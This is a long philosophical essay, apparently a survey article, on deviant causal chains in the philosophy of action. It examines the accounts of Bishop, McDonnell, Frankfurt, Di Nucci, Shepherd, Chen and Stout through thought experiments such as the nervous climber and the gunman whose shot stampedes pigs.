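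Bishop could instead accept that the graded jerk is an action. He allows that an artificial device could restore a disabled person's ability to act by carrying signals from her intentions to her muscles. If the man's nervousness produces the right movement for every intended distance, then perhaps it simply functions as an unusual nerve. This reply becomes more plausible as the movement becomes sensitive to more factors, such as the intended direction and speed of the reach and obstacles on the table. It is much less plausible if only the distance varies with the intention and the arm would knock over a glass on the way. But then we need to specify in the definition how many features of the movement must depend on the intention, and sensitivity, like plan matching, is a matter of degree.

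*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* raises a different objection, using an imagined case in which the feedback reaches the agent but is false. Mirrors and fake images give the agent misleading visual information about her body, which she uses to try to control her movements. In a well-known 1963 experiment, T. I. Nielsen showed people another person's hand moving in step with their own, and they were convinced that it was theirs. If the agent in the imagined case happens to move as she intends, the paper argues, she meets all of Bishop's conditions, but her success is still an accident.

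It is doubtful that she meets them all. If the match really is accidental, other intentions would presumably have produced movements that did not match them, so the sensitivity condition fails. If her movements would have matched whatever she had intended, it is hard to see why her success is an accident. The paper has a stronger objection to the natural remedy, which is to require that the feedback come from the movement itself. The information might originate in the movement and still reach the agent by some freak route. We would then have to explain how information must travel to arrive in the right way, which is the original problem again.

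Keil objects that sensitivity requires more than Davidson's theory provides. For Davidson, whether one event causes another does not depend on how we describe them, whereas sensitivity depends on the content of an intention and on what intentions with other contents would have caused. This objection is fair, but it applies only to those who want to keep Davidson's view of causation. Keil also objects that an agent cannot know, when she decides what to do, how her behaviour would have differed if she had intended something else. This seems less important, because a definition of action need not be a test the agent can carry out.

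Sensitivity to the situation may even help with Fred, who answered question 45 correctly because he accidentally circled a letter other than the one he meant to. If the options had been in a different order, a student who knew the answer would have filled in a different space. Fred would have been right only if his slip had happened to land on the correct letter again. Bishop's definition would still miss the fault, because it covers only the part of the causal chain that starts with the intention, and Fred's slip came earlier.

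### McDonnell's appeal to proportionality

On all these proposals, the climber's thoughts caused his hold to loosen, and the problem lies in how they caused it. McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, suggests that the problem is the causal claim itself. He relies on Stephen Yablo's 1992 constraint that a cause must be proportional to its effect, meaning that it must contain enough detail to produce the effect and no detail that the effect did not need.

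Yablo's example is a pigeon called Sophie, who has been trained to peck at all and only red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. If we say she pecked because it was scarlet, we wrongly suggest that a crimson triangle would not have worked, and if we say she pecked because it was coloured, we wrongly suggest that a blue one would have. The triangle's redness is the proportional cause, since redness was sufficient and required. Another pigeon, Alice, pecks only at scarlet things, so for her the proportional cause is the triangle's being scarlet. The shape is irrelevant to both birds, so a fully proportional description would leave it out.

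McDonnell thinks that deviant chains contain at least one link whose cause is not proportional to its effect. His clearest example comes from the theory of perception, where causal theorists say that a person sees something if it causes a matching experience in the right way. A man who has taken a hallucinogen stands among redwood trees, and their scent gives him a vivid image that happens to match the scene exactly, but he is not seeing the trees. The exact arrangement of the trees is not a proportional cause of his exact image, because many other arrangements of redwoods, or a synthetic substitute, would have given off the same scent.

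McDonnell treats the climber in the same way. The climber was thinking about loosening his grip on a rope, but according to McDonnell, he was unnerved by the more general thought of deliberately harming someone for his own benefit. That general thought is the proportional cause of his nervousness, but it does not match the loosening of his hold in the way the counterexample needs. The thought of loosening his grip does match, but it includes details that the nervousness did not require.

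The proposal faces a dilemma. If causal claims are true only when they are proportional, then drinking hemlock did not cause Socrates to die, because many other poisons would have killed him. McDonnell finds this implausible. If proportionality only makes a causal claim more informative, then the climber's specific thought still caused his hold to loosen, and the counterexample stands. McDonnell replies that causal theorists can avoid the choice by adding a clause to their definition that requires the causal connections to be proportional, whatever is true of causation in general.

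The clause succeeds only if proportionality favours the general thought over the specific one. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that the precise definition of proportionality cannot be used to choose between levels of description. The paper criticises interventionism, which explains causes in terms of what would happen if we changed them. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionism can explain why we prefer moderately abstract explanations. Neither discusses deviant chains, but McDonnell needs an answer like Blanchard's because his treatment of the climber depends on picking the right level.

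Even if we grant this choice of level, a small change to the case causes trouble. Suppose the climber once let a friend fall, and the only thought that unnerves him is that of loosening his grip on a rope. He can calmly contemplate harming people in other ways. Like Alice with her scarlet triangle, he responds to the specific thing, so the specific thought is now the proportional cause of his nervousness, yet he still loosens his hold by accident.

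McDonnell could look for the fault in the next link, between the nervousness and the loosening. He says that any other source of the same nervousness would have had the same effect, so perhaps the thought is not a proportional cause of the loosening, even if it is a proportional cause of the nervousness. But when a calm climber lets go on purpose, signals from his brain open his hand, and the same signals from any other source would have opened it too. If McDonnell's reasoning rules out the nervous climber's thought as a proportional cause of the loosening, it also rules out the calm climber's intention as a proportional cause of his letting go.

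## Guidance and control while the action is under way

In 1978 Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on the agent's relation to it while it is happening. He thought causal theorists were wrong to look instead at what leads up to the movement.

### Frankfurt's objections to prior causes

Frankfurt thought it easy to describe a mere bodily movement with any causal history that philosophers propose as the mark of action. The climber is one example. *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* sets out two more of his arguments, neither of which depends on freak cases.

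On a causal theory, an action and a mere happening can be exactly alike in themselves and differ only in their causes. Frankfurt inferred that, on such a theory, a person can't know that she is doing something from her awareness of what is going on now, but only from her understanding of what caused it. But a woman stirring soup doesn't seem to find out that she is stirring by considering what caused her arm to move.

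Frankfurt also held that a person is "in touch" with the movements of her body when she acts, in a way that she is not when they merely happen. A theory that includes only earlier causes cannot describe this contact. Such a theory is compatible with her losing all connection with her body at the moment the action begins, which is roughly what happens to the climber.

The argument from knowledge is the weaker of the two. People usually know what they intend without working it out, so the woman stirring soup already knows the relevant part of the history. The argument about being in touch is harder to answer, but it applies only to theories on which the mental cause operates only before the movement starts. An intention can also sustain an action, as Searle required. In an example from *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*, someone swimming the Channel keeps going because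 she still intends to get across, and she would climb aboard the boat if she gave up that intention.

### The coasting driver

Frankfurt begins with purposive behaviour, which he takes to be behaviour whose course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference, where whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. Suppose a gust of wind blows a paper bag across a bridge. The gust explains every swerve the bag makes. It also explains why a woman crossing the bridge lurches to the left, but it doesn't by itself explain why she then leans to the right to stay on course. That explanation also requires a mechanism in her that corrects her path when something disturbs it.

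Some purposive behaviour is not action. Carter recounts Frankfurt's example of a person's pupils dilating when the light fades. The dilation is purposive, but the person does not guide it. An action must be guided by the agent, not just by some mechanism inside her.

The agent need not be sophisticated, however. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quotes Frankfurt's claim that the contrast between active and passive bodily movement is the same in spiders as in us. A spider acts when it walks across a table, but not when it slides off because someone tilts the table. If Frankfurt is right, we cannot explain this difference with concepts that don't apply to spiders. Spiders presumably don't have Bratman's partial plans, so such plans cannot be what makes a movement an action, although they may still help to make human actions intentional.

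Guidance also does not require the agent to intervene. Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill by gravity alone. He is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never adjusts them. The car's movement is still under his guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so "more or less effectively". If he fell asleep and the car happened to follow the same path, he would no longer be guiding it.

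Di Nucci explains why guidance has to be passive in this way. If controlling a movement were a further action, an account that defined action by control would be circular. Being ready to intervene is not an action, so the account avoids this problem.

Requiring guidance also gives the right result for the climber. Once he is unnerved, he cannot stop his hold from loosening or change how it does. But guidance, like feedback, seems too much to require of a deliberate blink. Perhaps the person who blinks guides the blink in the sense that she could have refrained, but then her control lies in what happens before the movement, and Frankfurt told us not to look there.

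### Di Nucci's case against causalism

Di Nucci wants guidance to replace the causal theory, which he calls causalism. He begins by observing that the agents in the counterexamples lack control. The climber loses control of his hands, and the gunman cannot control the pigs. He argues that this is why the cases trouble us, so we must already think that intentional action requires control. If it does, a movement's causal history is not enough to make it an action, and causalism is false even if its defenders can handle every counterexample.

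Di Nucci admits that this argument is incomplete, because a causalist can agree that action requires control and then try to explain control in terms of causes. He therefore argues that the main attempts to explain it this way fail.

Di Nucci objects to Mele and Moser's plan condition, which excludes the stampede because the gunman planned for the bullet to hit his victim in the chest. He argues that this replaces the gunman's intention to shoot the victim dead with a more specific one. We can also build a new deviant case around the more specific intention. Suppose the bullet hits the victim in the chest, but she is wearing a bulletproof vest, and the impact knocks her onto a knife, which kills her. If we add detail to the plan to exclude this case, we can build another, and we will have to keep adding detail until the plan is too specific for anyone to have had in mind.

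Di Nucci also describes a case in which Ian intends to kill Jen by putting a bullet through her forehead. His shot is inaccurate, but an invisible superhero takes control of the bullet halfway and steers it exactly where Ian meant it to go. Although everything matches Ian's plan, Di Nucci concludes that Ian did not kill Jen, because he did not control the bullet. A freak gust of wind would test the role of control better than the superhero, whose decision to kill Jen may be affecting our judgement. If a gust had steered the bullet, we would probably say that Ian killed her but that his success was an accident.

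Markus Schlosser defended causalism by requiring that the intention cause the movement in virtue of its content, that is, because of what it is an intention to do. He argued that the climber's nervousness has no such content and so breaks the link between the intention's content and the movement. Torbjörn Tännsjö replied that many of the small movements in kicking a ball are not responses to the content of the wish to kick it, yet kicking it is intentional. Di Nucci objected that the climber is nervous because of what he intends to do, and that an intention to have a drink after the climb would probably have calmed him. He concluded that the content of the climber's intention does help to explain the loosening, and that Schlosser needs to say more about how it should do so.

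Di Nucci thinks control explains these cases better. But his explanation of the gunman's case, like Searle's requirement, seems to exclude ordinary shootings as well, because nobody can control a bullet in flight. If we say that a marksman controls the death by controlling his aim, then a herdsman who knows that a shot always sends his pigs charging down a particular lane can control a death in the same way.

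In discussing someone who plans to kill by stampede, Di Nucci appeals to the view that we cannot intend what we believe we won't achieve, so a beginner who hits a hole-in-one does not do it intentionally. This view doesn't help with a herdsman who stampedes pigs and rightly expects to succeed. He kills intentionally even though he cannot steer the pigs once they are running. So for results outside the body, control seems to depend on how reliably an agent can bring them about, not on whether he could still intervene.

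### What the driver has to want

Mele, whom Di Nucci quotes, gave a causalist reading of Frankfurt's driver and named him Al. Mele argued that Al could not be *satisfied* with the car's speed and direction unless he had some desire or intention about how it moves. It is natural to say that Al coasts because he wants to, and to understand this "because" causally.

Di Nucci replies that Mele shows only that Al could intend to coast, not that he must. Perhaps Al intends only to get home, and lets the car coast because coasting doesn't prevent him from getting there. In that case he lacks an intention not to coast, but the lack of an intention is not a mental state that could cause anything.

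He supports this with Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions. A bystander sees a child drowning, intends not to jump in, and doesn't. Sartorio argues that the bystander fails to jump in because he did not form the intention to jump in, not because he formed the intention not to. If coasting is likewise an omission to intervene, Al's lack of an intention to intervene explains it better than any intention he has.

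These arguments count against a causal theory on which Al coasts intentionally only if he specifically intends to coast. Many causal theorists have already dropped that requirement along with the Simple View. Di Nucci still leaves Al with an intention to get home. If Al lacked that intention too, it would be hard to say what he is ready to correct. A drift to the left needs correcting only if he wants to stay on the road, and this want must be able to influence his steering.

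Di Nucci accepts that intentions may play some causal role in action and that guidance may itself consist of causal mechanisms, but he denies that causes with exactly the right content are necessary and sufficient for intentional action. *Die Natur der menschlichen Handlung in Bezug auf Frankfurts Handlungstheorie* combines the two approaches, so that causes start an action, its aim gives it a direction, and guidance carries it out. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) instead finds the existing versions of the theory without mental causes problematic, and recommends Elizabeth Anscombe's approach because she took seriously Frankfurt's claim that actions and mere movements are inherently different.

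### Guidance can go wrong too

If guidance consists of causal mechanisms, a causalist can point out that these may work in a deviant way, just as the link between an intention and a movement may. Suppose Al's car drifts towards the edge of the road. The sight terrifies him, and his arms jerk, turning the wheel just far enough to correct the drift. Suppose also that he is built so that fear would jerk his arms by the right amount whenever the car drifted. Adjustments would then compensate for interference with the car's course, but Al would not be making them.

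Frankfurt could answer that a mechanism in Al, rather than Al himself, is guiding the car, just as a mechanism guides the dilation of a person's pupils. That seems correct, but it relies on a distinction between guidance by the agent and guidance by a mechanism inside him. *Frankfurt's Further Objections* raises two problems for his view, which are what guidance is and when it is attributable to an agent. Without an explanation of guidance by the agent, "the agent's own guidance" is no clearer than "in the right way". Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, tries to provide one using empirical psychology.

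Bishop's appeal to feedback raises a similar problem. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* asks whether the same intention both starts and regulates a movement. If so, Bishop has to explain how a single intention persists and monitors what is happening. If another intention takes over, he has to explain how the two work together. Either way, there is another causal link, which nerves or luck could also disrupt.

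### Shepherd's account of control

If control is causal, a causal theorist needs an account of it that does not presuppose non-deviant causation. Shepherd proposed one in *The Contours of Control* (2013). He assumes that an intention contains a plan, and that behaviour can match the plan more or less closely. For example, Becky, a basketball player, intends to put the ball through the hoop without it touching the rim. If it touches the rim and then drops in, the match is close but imperfect.

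A match is not enough for control, however. Frankie is a hopeless batter who has seen a film about believing in yourself. He shuts his eyes, swings hard with the intention of hitting a home run, and hits one. He did what he intended, but he could hardly do it again. Shepherd therefore measures control by how repeatable the success is. We keep Frankie's intention fixed and vary other things, such as the speed and height of the pitch and how tired he is. We then count how often he succeeds:

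> degree of control = number of circumstances in C in which the agent reaches L ÷ total number of circumstances in C

Here C is the set of circumstances we consider and L is the required closeness of the match. In Shepherd's example, Bill intends to hit the bullseye with a dart in each of 100 circumstances. His dart hits it 11 times, lands within one inch 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is 0.11 if L is a bullseye, 0.46 if L is within one inch, and 0.82 if L is within five inches.

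The result depends on C. A set containing only Frankie's home run and one miss would give him a score of 0.5, from which we could learn almost nothing about his control, so C must be large. Shepherd distinguishes several ways of choosing C. We measure an agent's "narrow" control by keeping his surroundings constant and varying only his own condition, and his "wide" control by varying the surroundings too. "Hot" control covers circumstances that include interfering motivation, such as fear, and "cold" control covers circumstances without it. Nic normally makes 91% of his free throws, but nervousness makes him miss one that would have saved the game. He may have a lot of cold control and much less hot control. Shepherd doubts that there is any precise fact about how much control someone has in total.

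He uses this measure to define non-deviant causation. In simplified form, an agent's intention causes her behaviour non-deviantly in a particular circumstance if and only if:

1. the behaviour matches the intention to a degree that is within the normal range for that agent across a large and well-selected set of circumstances, which includes the actual one; and
2. the causal pathways that produce the behaviour are the ones normally responsible for her successes at reaching that degree of match across the set.

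"Normal" has a statistical meaning here. If a golfer usually gets her ball onto the fairway by hitting it straight, a shot that gets there by bouncing off a tree fails the second condition. The gunman's shot fails too, since wild shots do not generally kill their targets.

The definition does not require agents to succeed most of the time. Dwight, for example, makes half his free throws. If the same causal pathway produces his hits and his misses, he exercises as much control when he misses as when he scores, and the difference in outcome is due to noise. Shepherd can therefore treat a difficult shot that goes in as non-deviant, provided the player made it in his usual way.

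Repeatability also helps distinguish two cases that are hard to tell apart by sensitivity. Erasmus Mayr describes a man who can wiggle his ears but cannot vary how he wiggles them, and another who cannot wiggle his ears but whose intention to do so happens to make them twitch. Neither man's ears would have moved without his intention, but finer changes to the intention would not have changed the movement. The first man can wiggle his ears again whenever he wants to, while the second presumably cannot.

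### What fixes "normal"

The climber is a harder test for Shepherd, who holds that the causal pathway in such cases will not in general lead to success. That is true of most things a nervous person might try to do, such as threading a needle, but the climber intends to let go of a rope, and nervousness tends to loosen people's grip.

Suppose C contains 100 varied occasions on which he intends to let go of a rope. On 98 he calmly opens his hands, and on the other two his nerves loosen them. Opening his hands calmly is the normal pathway, so Shepherd's definition correctly classifies the nervous loosening as deviant. Now suppose C contains 100 occasions on which he is holding another man and intends to drop him. On 95 of them he might panic and loosen his hold. Panic is then the pathway normally responsible for his successes, so the definition implies that his intention caused the loosening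 non-deviantly.

We need some reason to prefer the first set. Shepherd says that a set is well selected if it gives us an interesting measure of control, and allows that different sets suit different purposes. This flexibility is useful for comparing darts players but less attractive here, because whether the climber dropped his partner intentionally shouldn't depend on which of his characteristics we find interesting. We also can't choose the set by asking which one gives the right verdict, because that would make the definition circular. Requiring the set to resemble the climber's actual circumstances would make things worse, because those circumstances include the thought of killing a man and the fear it causes.

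A defender could accept the second verdict and say that dropping people is easy for this climber. But the climber, like Adams's man with the vase, would have dropped his partner even if he had changed his mind once the shaking started. Shepherd's measure does not capture this because it keeps the intention fixed in every circumstance, and testing for sensitivity requires varying it.

Requiring both sensitivity and repeatability, which therefore seems natural, would exclude the climber but not the man at the table whose nervous jerks are exactly as long as the reach he intends. If he jerks like this every time, his jerks are both sensitive and repeatable, and they are his normal way of succeeding.

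The choice of circumstances C can also exclude genuine actions. In Peacocke's example, a person can move as she intends only because a substance happens to be present in her brain. Her success is normal if the substance is present throughout C, but abnormal if C includes circumstances without it. We could avoid counting by taking "normal" to mean characteristic of a certain mechanism, as Stout does, but we would then have to identify the mechanism.

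### Attention and motor representation

Some philosophers have looked to cognitive science for the characteristic route from intention to movement, as Goldman suggested. Wayne Wu begins with what he calls the Many-Many Problem, which is that an agent could respond to many things in many ways but must connect one thing with one response to act at all. A woman at a kitchen table, for example, might pick up the cup, push the plate or turn off the radio. Her intention to drink biases the selection towards the cup, and her attention to the cup then supplies the information that guides her hand. Wu holds that an agent controls what she does when her intention solves the problem by directing an appropriate coupling of attention and response.

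Wu can say that the climber's fingers slipped without any such selection. But suppose the climber's intention directs his attention to his fingers, and staring at them makes him so anxious that they slip. His attention is now part of the causal chain, and he still does not let go intentionally. Wu could reply that this coupling of attention and response is not "appropriate", but he would have to define that word without relying on the idea of control.

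Others look more closely at the motor system. Chen's *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* (2025) examines four such theories. It introduces them with Elisabeth Pacherie's model, which divides intention into three levels. Sam's distal intention is to attend a conference. A proximal intention adapts his plan to the situation he perceives, for example by directing him to the door in front of him. A motor intention represents the detailed movements of his arm and hand, and monitors and corrects them on a very short timescale. Because the motor intention operates during the movement, the model gives guidance a definite place in the causal chain.

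Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia pointed out that intentions and motor representations have to be coordinated. The content of an intention to open a door can be put into a sentence, whereas a motor representation specifies movements in its own format. They asked how the two come to match, if not by accident, and called this the interface problem. They suggested that an intention can refer to an action by pointing to a motor representation of it, much as we can refer to a route by pointing to a line on a map and saying "follow that route".

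Myrto Mylopoulos and Pacherie propose an intermediate level of motor schemas, which store the general features of an action, such as the order and relative speed of its parts. By performing an action, a person acquires an "executable" concept of it, which is connected to the right schema and which she can use in an intention. The schema then leads to a detailed motor representation suited to the occasion. Chen reports the objection that this only moves the problem, because something still has to connect the concept with the right schema. The learning that produced the concept may connect them, but it could also connect them wrongly.

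The two remaining theories bring the levels closer together. Shepherd has suggested that some intentions have both kinds of content. Gabriele Ferretti and Silvano Zipoli Caiani argue that intentions and motor representations share a motor format. Both theories draw on experiments, which Chen describes:

| Experiment | What participants did | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Day and colleagues, 2016 | Aimed a cursor at a target while the screen misrepresented the position of their hand, and reported before each movement where they were aiming | Their movements shifted to compensate for the false feedback, and this unconscious learning was weaker when they aimed farther from the place they usually reported |
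| Gentilucci and Gangitano, 1998 | Reached for rods labelled "long" or "short" | The words affected how they moved their arms |
| Hauk and colleagues, 2004 | Read verbs for movements of the hand, foot or mouth | The corresponding motor regions of the brain became active |
| Buccino and colleagues, 2005 | Listened to sentences about actions while researchers stimulated their brains magnetically | The sentences altered motor activity, particularly for the muscles involved in the action described |

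The first experiment is the most relevant because it suggests that what people intend affects how their motor systems adapt. Chen notes that it supports a close connection between intentions and motor representations but does not show that intentions have two kinds of content. None of these experiments compared an intentional movement with one that matched an intention by accident, so they do not show what distinguishes the two.

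Chen's main objection is that a movement can be deviant even when the agent's motor representations are normal. John intends to kneel and propose marriage. The stress gives him cramps, which lower him onto one knee so smoothly that he doesn't notice anything wrong. Jane intends to raise her hand at a presentation, but a muscle spasm raises it. Jun's anxiety about his golf swing tenses and relaxes his muscles in exactly the pattern of his usual swing. In each case the movement matches both the intention and the motor representation, but Chen thinks it is not an intentional action.

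Jane's case is not a counterexample to causalism, because Chen also stipulates that her spasm has nothing to do with her intention. Since her intention didn't cause her hand to go up, even the simplest causal theory can say that she did not raise it intentionally. John and Jun are better examples, since their intentions contribute to the stress or anxiety that moves them. Chen argues that such cases are realistic because people with dystonia, a disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions, can make movements that look intentional. He cites no particular study for this, and dystonia is better known for disrupting practised movements than for imitating them. However, the cases don't need to be realistic, because a counterexample to a definition only has to be possible.

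A defender of motor representations can give a better reply by requiring the representation to control the movement. On Pacherie's model, a motor intention represents a movement and also produces and corrects it. But cramps lower John to the floor, and his motor representation merely happens to match what they do. The requirement handles the cases of John and Jun, but it raises the question of what counts as control. Anxiety might cause the representation itself, or distort the signals it sends in a way that luckily produces the right swing.

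Chen concludes that we should stop looking for the right causal chain and suggests, following Wu, that intentions bias our movements instead of causing them. But biasing a process affects how it turns out, and Wu himself regards biasing as part of an intention's causal role. An intention that makes someone anxious can also bias his movements, sometimes towards exactly what he intended.

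## Intentional activity as the working of a mechanism

Armstrong appeals to the plan, Peacocke to sensitivity and Shepherd to repeatability, but all three put conditions on the link between an intention and what it causes. Stout (2002), in *The right structure for a causal theory of action*, instead argues that causal notions concern how a result comes about rather than what brings it about, and that describing how it comes about means saying which process it belongs to.

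### Chains and processes

Stout (2007), in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, contrasts two models of causation. In the chain model, which he thinks dominates the philosophy of causation, one general relation links every cause to its effect. We could draw the causal structure of the whole world as a network of arrows between events and states, in which every arrow means the same thing. In the process model, which he takes from Aristotle, each arrow would have to stand for a different sort of process. We can still ask what caused what, but we can also ask how, and adding more events between the cause and the effect doesn't tell us. We have to name a mechanism, since a process is the working of a mechanism. A mechanism is anything with a potentiality for characteristic results in given circumstances.

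His main example is the wind drying the washing. On the chain model, the wind dries the washing if and only if something about the wind causes the washing to be dry. But suppose the washing is in a tumble dryer. The wind blows open a window, which bangs into the button that turns on the dryer, and the washing is soon dry. The wind caused the washing to be dry but did not dry it. This deviant causal chain involves no mind, so deviance is not peculiar to intentions.

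Stout replaces the chain analysis with a general schema, in which *F* stands for a causal verb such as "dry". In slightly simplified form, it is:

> S *F*s O if and only if O's having the quality that goes with *F* belongs to a process, and that process is the working of an *F*-mechanism that S embodies.

To apply the schema, we need to know the characteristic results of wind-drying. Stout suggests, roughly, that the stronger the wind and the longer the washing is in it, the drier the washing gets, until it is completely dry. This does not hold in the case of the tumble dryer, because once the window has hit the button, the washing would dry just as fast if the wind dropped. The dryer embodies the drying mechanism at work there, and the wind embodies only a capacity to push things around.

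The process model also changes how we should understand the old dispute about whether reasons are causes. Gilbert Ryle distinguished two explanations of why a pane of glass broke, that a stone hit it and that it was brittle. He counted only the first as causal, and thought reasons explain actions the way brittleness explains the breaking. Melden also denied that a motive is an earlier event that brings the action about. Stout thinks their arguments count only against the view that reasons are links in a causal chain. If the working of a mechanism is also a kind of causation, Ryle and Melden could be right that reasons are not such links, and Davidson could still be right that reasons explain actions causally.

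### From drying to acting

The schema needs a result for the agent to bring about. When a woman raises her arm, the result is that her arm rises. Stout suggests that each activity has its own characteristic structure of results. For eating a banana, it is roughly that the banana passes through one's own mouth into one's own digestive system. The result can't just be that the banana gets eaten, since Stout could bring that about by giving it to his four-year-old daughter. Nor can it be that one eats the banana, because eating a banana would then be causing oneself to eat a banana, which would in turn be causing oneself to cause oneself to eat one, and so on without end.

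If G stands for the results, Stout's theory of action is that an agent intentionally causes things to be G if and only if:

1. their being G belongs to a process;
2. the process is the working of a mechanism that the agent embodies; and
3. the mechanism characteristically results in whatever should happen for things to be G, according to some version of practical rationality.

The third condition specifies the kind of mechanism required. Suppose a man is posting a letter. For the letter to get into the postal system, he should walk to the post box, and he does. If the box turned out to be sealed, he should look for another, and if the mechanism is of the right kind, he would. "Should" has no moral force here, since it is equally true that for a poisoner's victim to die, the poison should go into the cup. Charles Taylor had proposed something similar in 1964, when he wrote that teleological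 explanations, which explain things by their ends, use laws stating that behaviour occurs because some end requires it.

The conditions do not mention an intention. Stout explained why he leaves it out in an earlier work, *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991). A causal theorist identifies intentional action by first identifying an intention, but Stout thinks we can attribute intentions only to something we already take to be capable of purposeful activity. Having an intention means that one would behave in certain ways in indefinitely many situations. We can often tell what someone intends before she acts, but only because we already know how people with purposes behave.

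Stout also thinks that the ordinary reason for an action is a fact, not a belief. In one of his examples, Boris returned a jacket because he could not afford it. Most philosophers would say the immediate explanation is that Boris *thought* he could not afford it. Stout denies that we have to understand the first explanation in terms of the second. This is why the formula refers to what should happen for things to be G, not to what the agent believes would help.

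People often act on false beliefs, however, or pursue foolish goals. Stout allows for this with the phrase "some version of practical rationality". A version is a way of making recommendations for action. It must include some kind of reasoning from ends to means, and it must be sensitive to how things are. But it may also contain fixed goals that nothing justifies and fixed assumptions that are false. For example, a version might contain the goal of eating a banana and the false assumption that there is one in the kitchen. It then recommends going to the kitchen, a recommendation derived from the fixed goal, the assumption and where the agent is.

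Irrational behaviour can therefore be intentional if it is rational relative to such a version. Suppose a man throws salt over his shoulder whenever he breaks a mirror, to ward off bad luck. The assumption that salt works is false, but he picks up the salt cellar because that is what he should do if it were true, and if the cellar is empty he gets more from the cupboard. Stout treats people who act for no particular reason in the same way. Someone may eat a banana without being hungry or especially wanting one. Nothing supports the goal, but the way she peels the banana and brings it to her mouth is still sensitive to what she should do to achieve it.

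Stout says that a mechanism need not always produce its characteristic results, because it has operating conditions, and the results may not appear when one of them is missing. Someone posting a letter who faints on the pavement still embodied the right kind of mechanism before he fainted.

The formula also requires that the result *belong* to the process, not merely occur while the process is going on. Stout's thesis contrasts the spreading of a fire with the final of the 1990 football World Cup. If a piece of wood catches light as part of the spreading of the fire, then the spreading determined that it would catch light. The final also had parts, but it did not determine any of them. Only a process determines what belongs to it, which entitles us to say that the process explains the result. What it takes for the *agent* to embody a mechanism is a separate question, which matters when someone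 else is involved.

Stout gets an account of trying by dropping the first condition. An agent is trying to make things G if a mechanism that she embodies is working, and the mechanism generally results in what should happen for things to be G, according to some version of practical rationality. A woman who walks to a post box to post a letter, not knowing that the box has been removed, is trying to post it because the same mechanism is working as when she succeeds. She may not be doing what she really should to post it, but she is doing what she should according to a version of practical rationality that includes her mistake about the box. Causal theorists usually describe trying as something that occurs early in the causal chain, whereas for Stout it lasts as long as the activity.

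### The climber, the nephew and the pigs

For the climber to be free of the man on his rope, his grip should loosen, and it does. But the loosening is part of the working of his nerves, which characteristically make his hands shake and weaken, roughly in proportion to his fear. His nerves would have weakened his hands just the same if he had needed to open a safety latch to be free of the man. They do not characteristically result in what should happen for him to be free of the man, so he does not let go intentionally. This holds whether a desire or a fully formed intention frightened him, because the formula does not depend on what set off his nerves.

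Someone might try to avoid this result by inventing a version of practical rationality on which loosening one's grip is always the thing to do. Stout can reply that this is not a version of practical rationality, because it involves no reasoning about means and does not respond to the facts. He can also answer the case that was awkward for Shepherd, in which panic is the climber's normal way of dropping people. Stout does not use "characteristic" in a statistical sense. However often panic loosens the climber's hands, it would do so whether or not loosening them was the way to drop anyone.

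The nephew who loses control of his car through agitation is like the climber. If he is merely driving recklessly, his driving belongs to a mechanism of roughly the right kind, but one for getting to wherever he is going. If his uncle had been walking in the next street, the car would have taken the same route. So the mechanism does not result in what should happen *for his uncle's death*, and the nephew does not kill him intentionally.

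The case is harder if the nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him there, and on the way he runs over a pedestrian he hasn't seen, who is his uncle. Driving to the house is what should happen for the uncle to die, so a mechanism of exactly the right kind is working. The nephew embodies this mechanism, and it has put his car on that road at that moment. The second and third conditions hold. To deny that the nephew killed his uncle intentionally, Stout has to say that the death is not part of the process.

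The same is true of the gunman. By Stout's own definition, he is trying to kill his victim, and his aiming and firing belong to the working of the right kind of mechanism. In the circumstances, firing in that direction was even a good way to get the victim killed. The only question is whether the death under the pigs' feet also belongs to the process.

There is some reason to answer that it doesn't. The gunman's aim depends on where his victim is standing and how bullets fly, but not on the pigs. If the herd had been in a pen, he would have fired in the same way and the victim would have lived. A herdsman who kills by stampede does take account of where the pigs are and which way they will run, so a death that they cause can belong to what he is doing. On this suggestion, a later stage belongs to a process if the agent took account of it in the earlier stages. This gives plausible verdicts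 on both killings and on the nephew, who drove without taking account of a pedestrian he had not seen. But it is very close to comparing the result with the agent's grounds for expecting success, as a defender of plan matching might. It also doesn't help to classify Adams's case of the shooter who hits a burglar by way of a lamp post.

Stout's account therefore handles primary deviance better than secondary deviance. In primary deviance the movement is not an action, and the description of the mechanism is usually enough to show this. The right mechanism is at work in secondary deviance, where the agent does act but the result comes about oddly, so whether the result counts as intentional depends entirely on what it means for a result to belong to the mechanism's working.

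### Whether the account is immune to deviance

Stout claims that the process model is immune to deviant chains "precisely because it does not employ the idea of a causal chain". He argues that there is no space within the working of a mechanism for a deviant chain. If a deviant chain did produce the result, the result would belong to the working of some other mechanism.

But the accidents that made causal chains a problem can also arise for an account that does not mention chains. Suppose the washing is on a line indoors, beside an open window, and the wind has half dried it. A gust then knocks a switch that turns on a heater, which dries the washing the rest of the way. A wind-drying process was going on, the wind embodied the mechanism, and the washing ended up dry. It seems right to say that its becoming completely dry did not belong to that process, but the claim that the process model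 has no room for deviance does not explain why. It implies only that whatever we count as deviant we must also count as not belonging to the process.

Stout concedes much of this. He says that the philosophy of causation still has important work to do in explaining what it is for an event to belong to a process, and that until someone does it, the suspicion that similar counterexamples exist "cannot be completely eradicated". He adds that the notion of belonging to a process is no more mysterious than that of one event resulting from another.

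The comparison is fair as a defence of processes, but it doesn't fully support the claim of immunity. A causal theorist had to explain which causal routes count, not causation in general, and Stout relies on "belongs to" to do this. He still makes some progress, because the same notion applies to wind and washing as to intention and movement. If he is right, action never posed a special problem that only a theory of the mind could solve.

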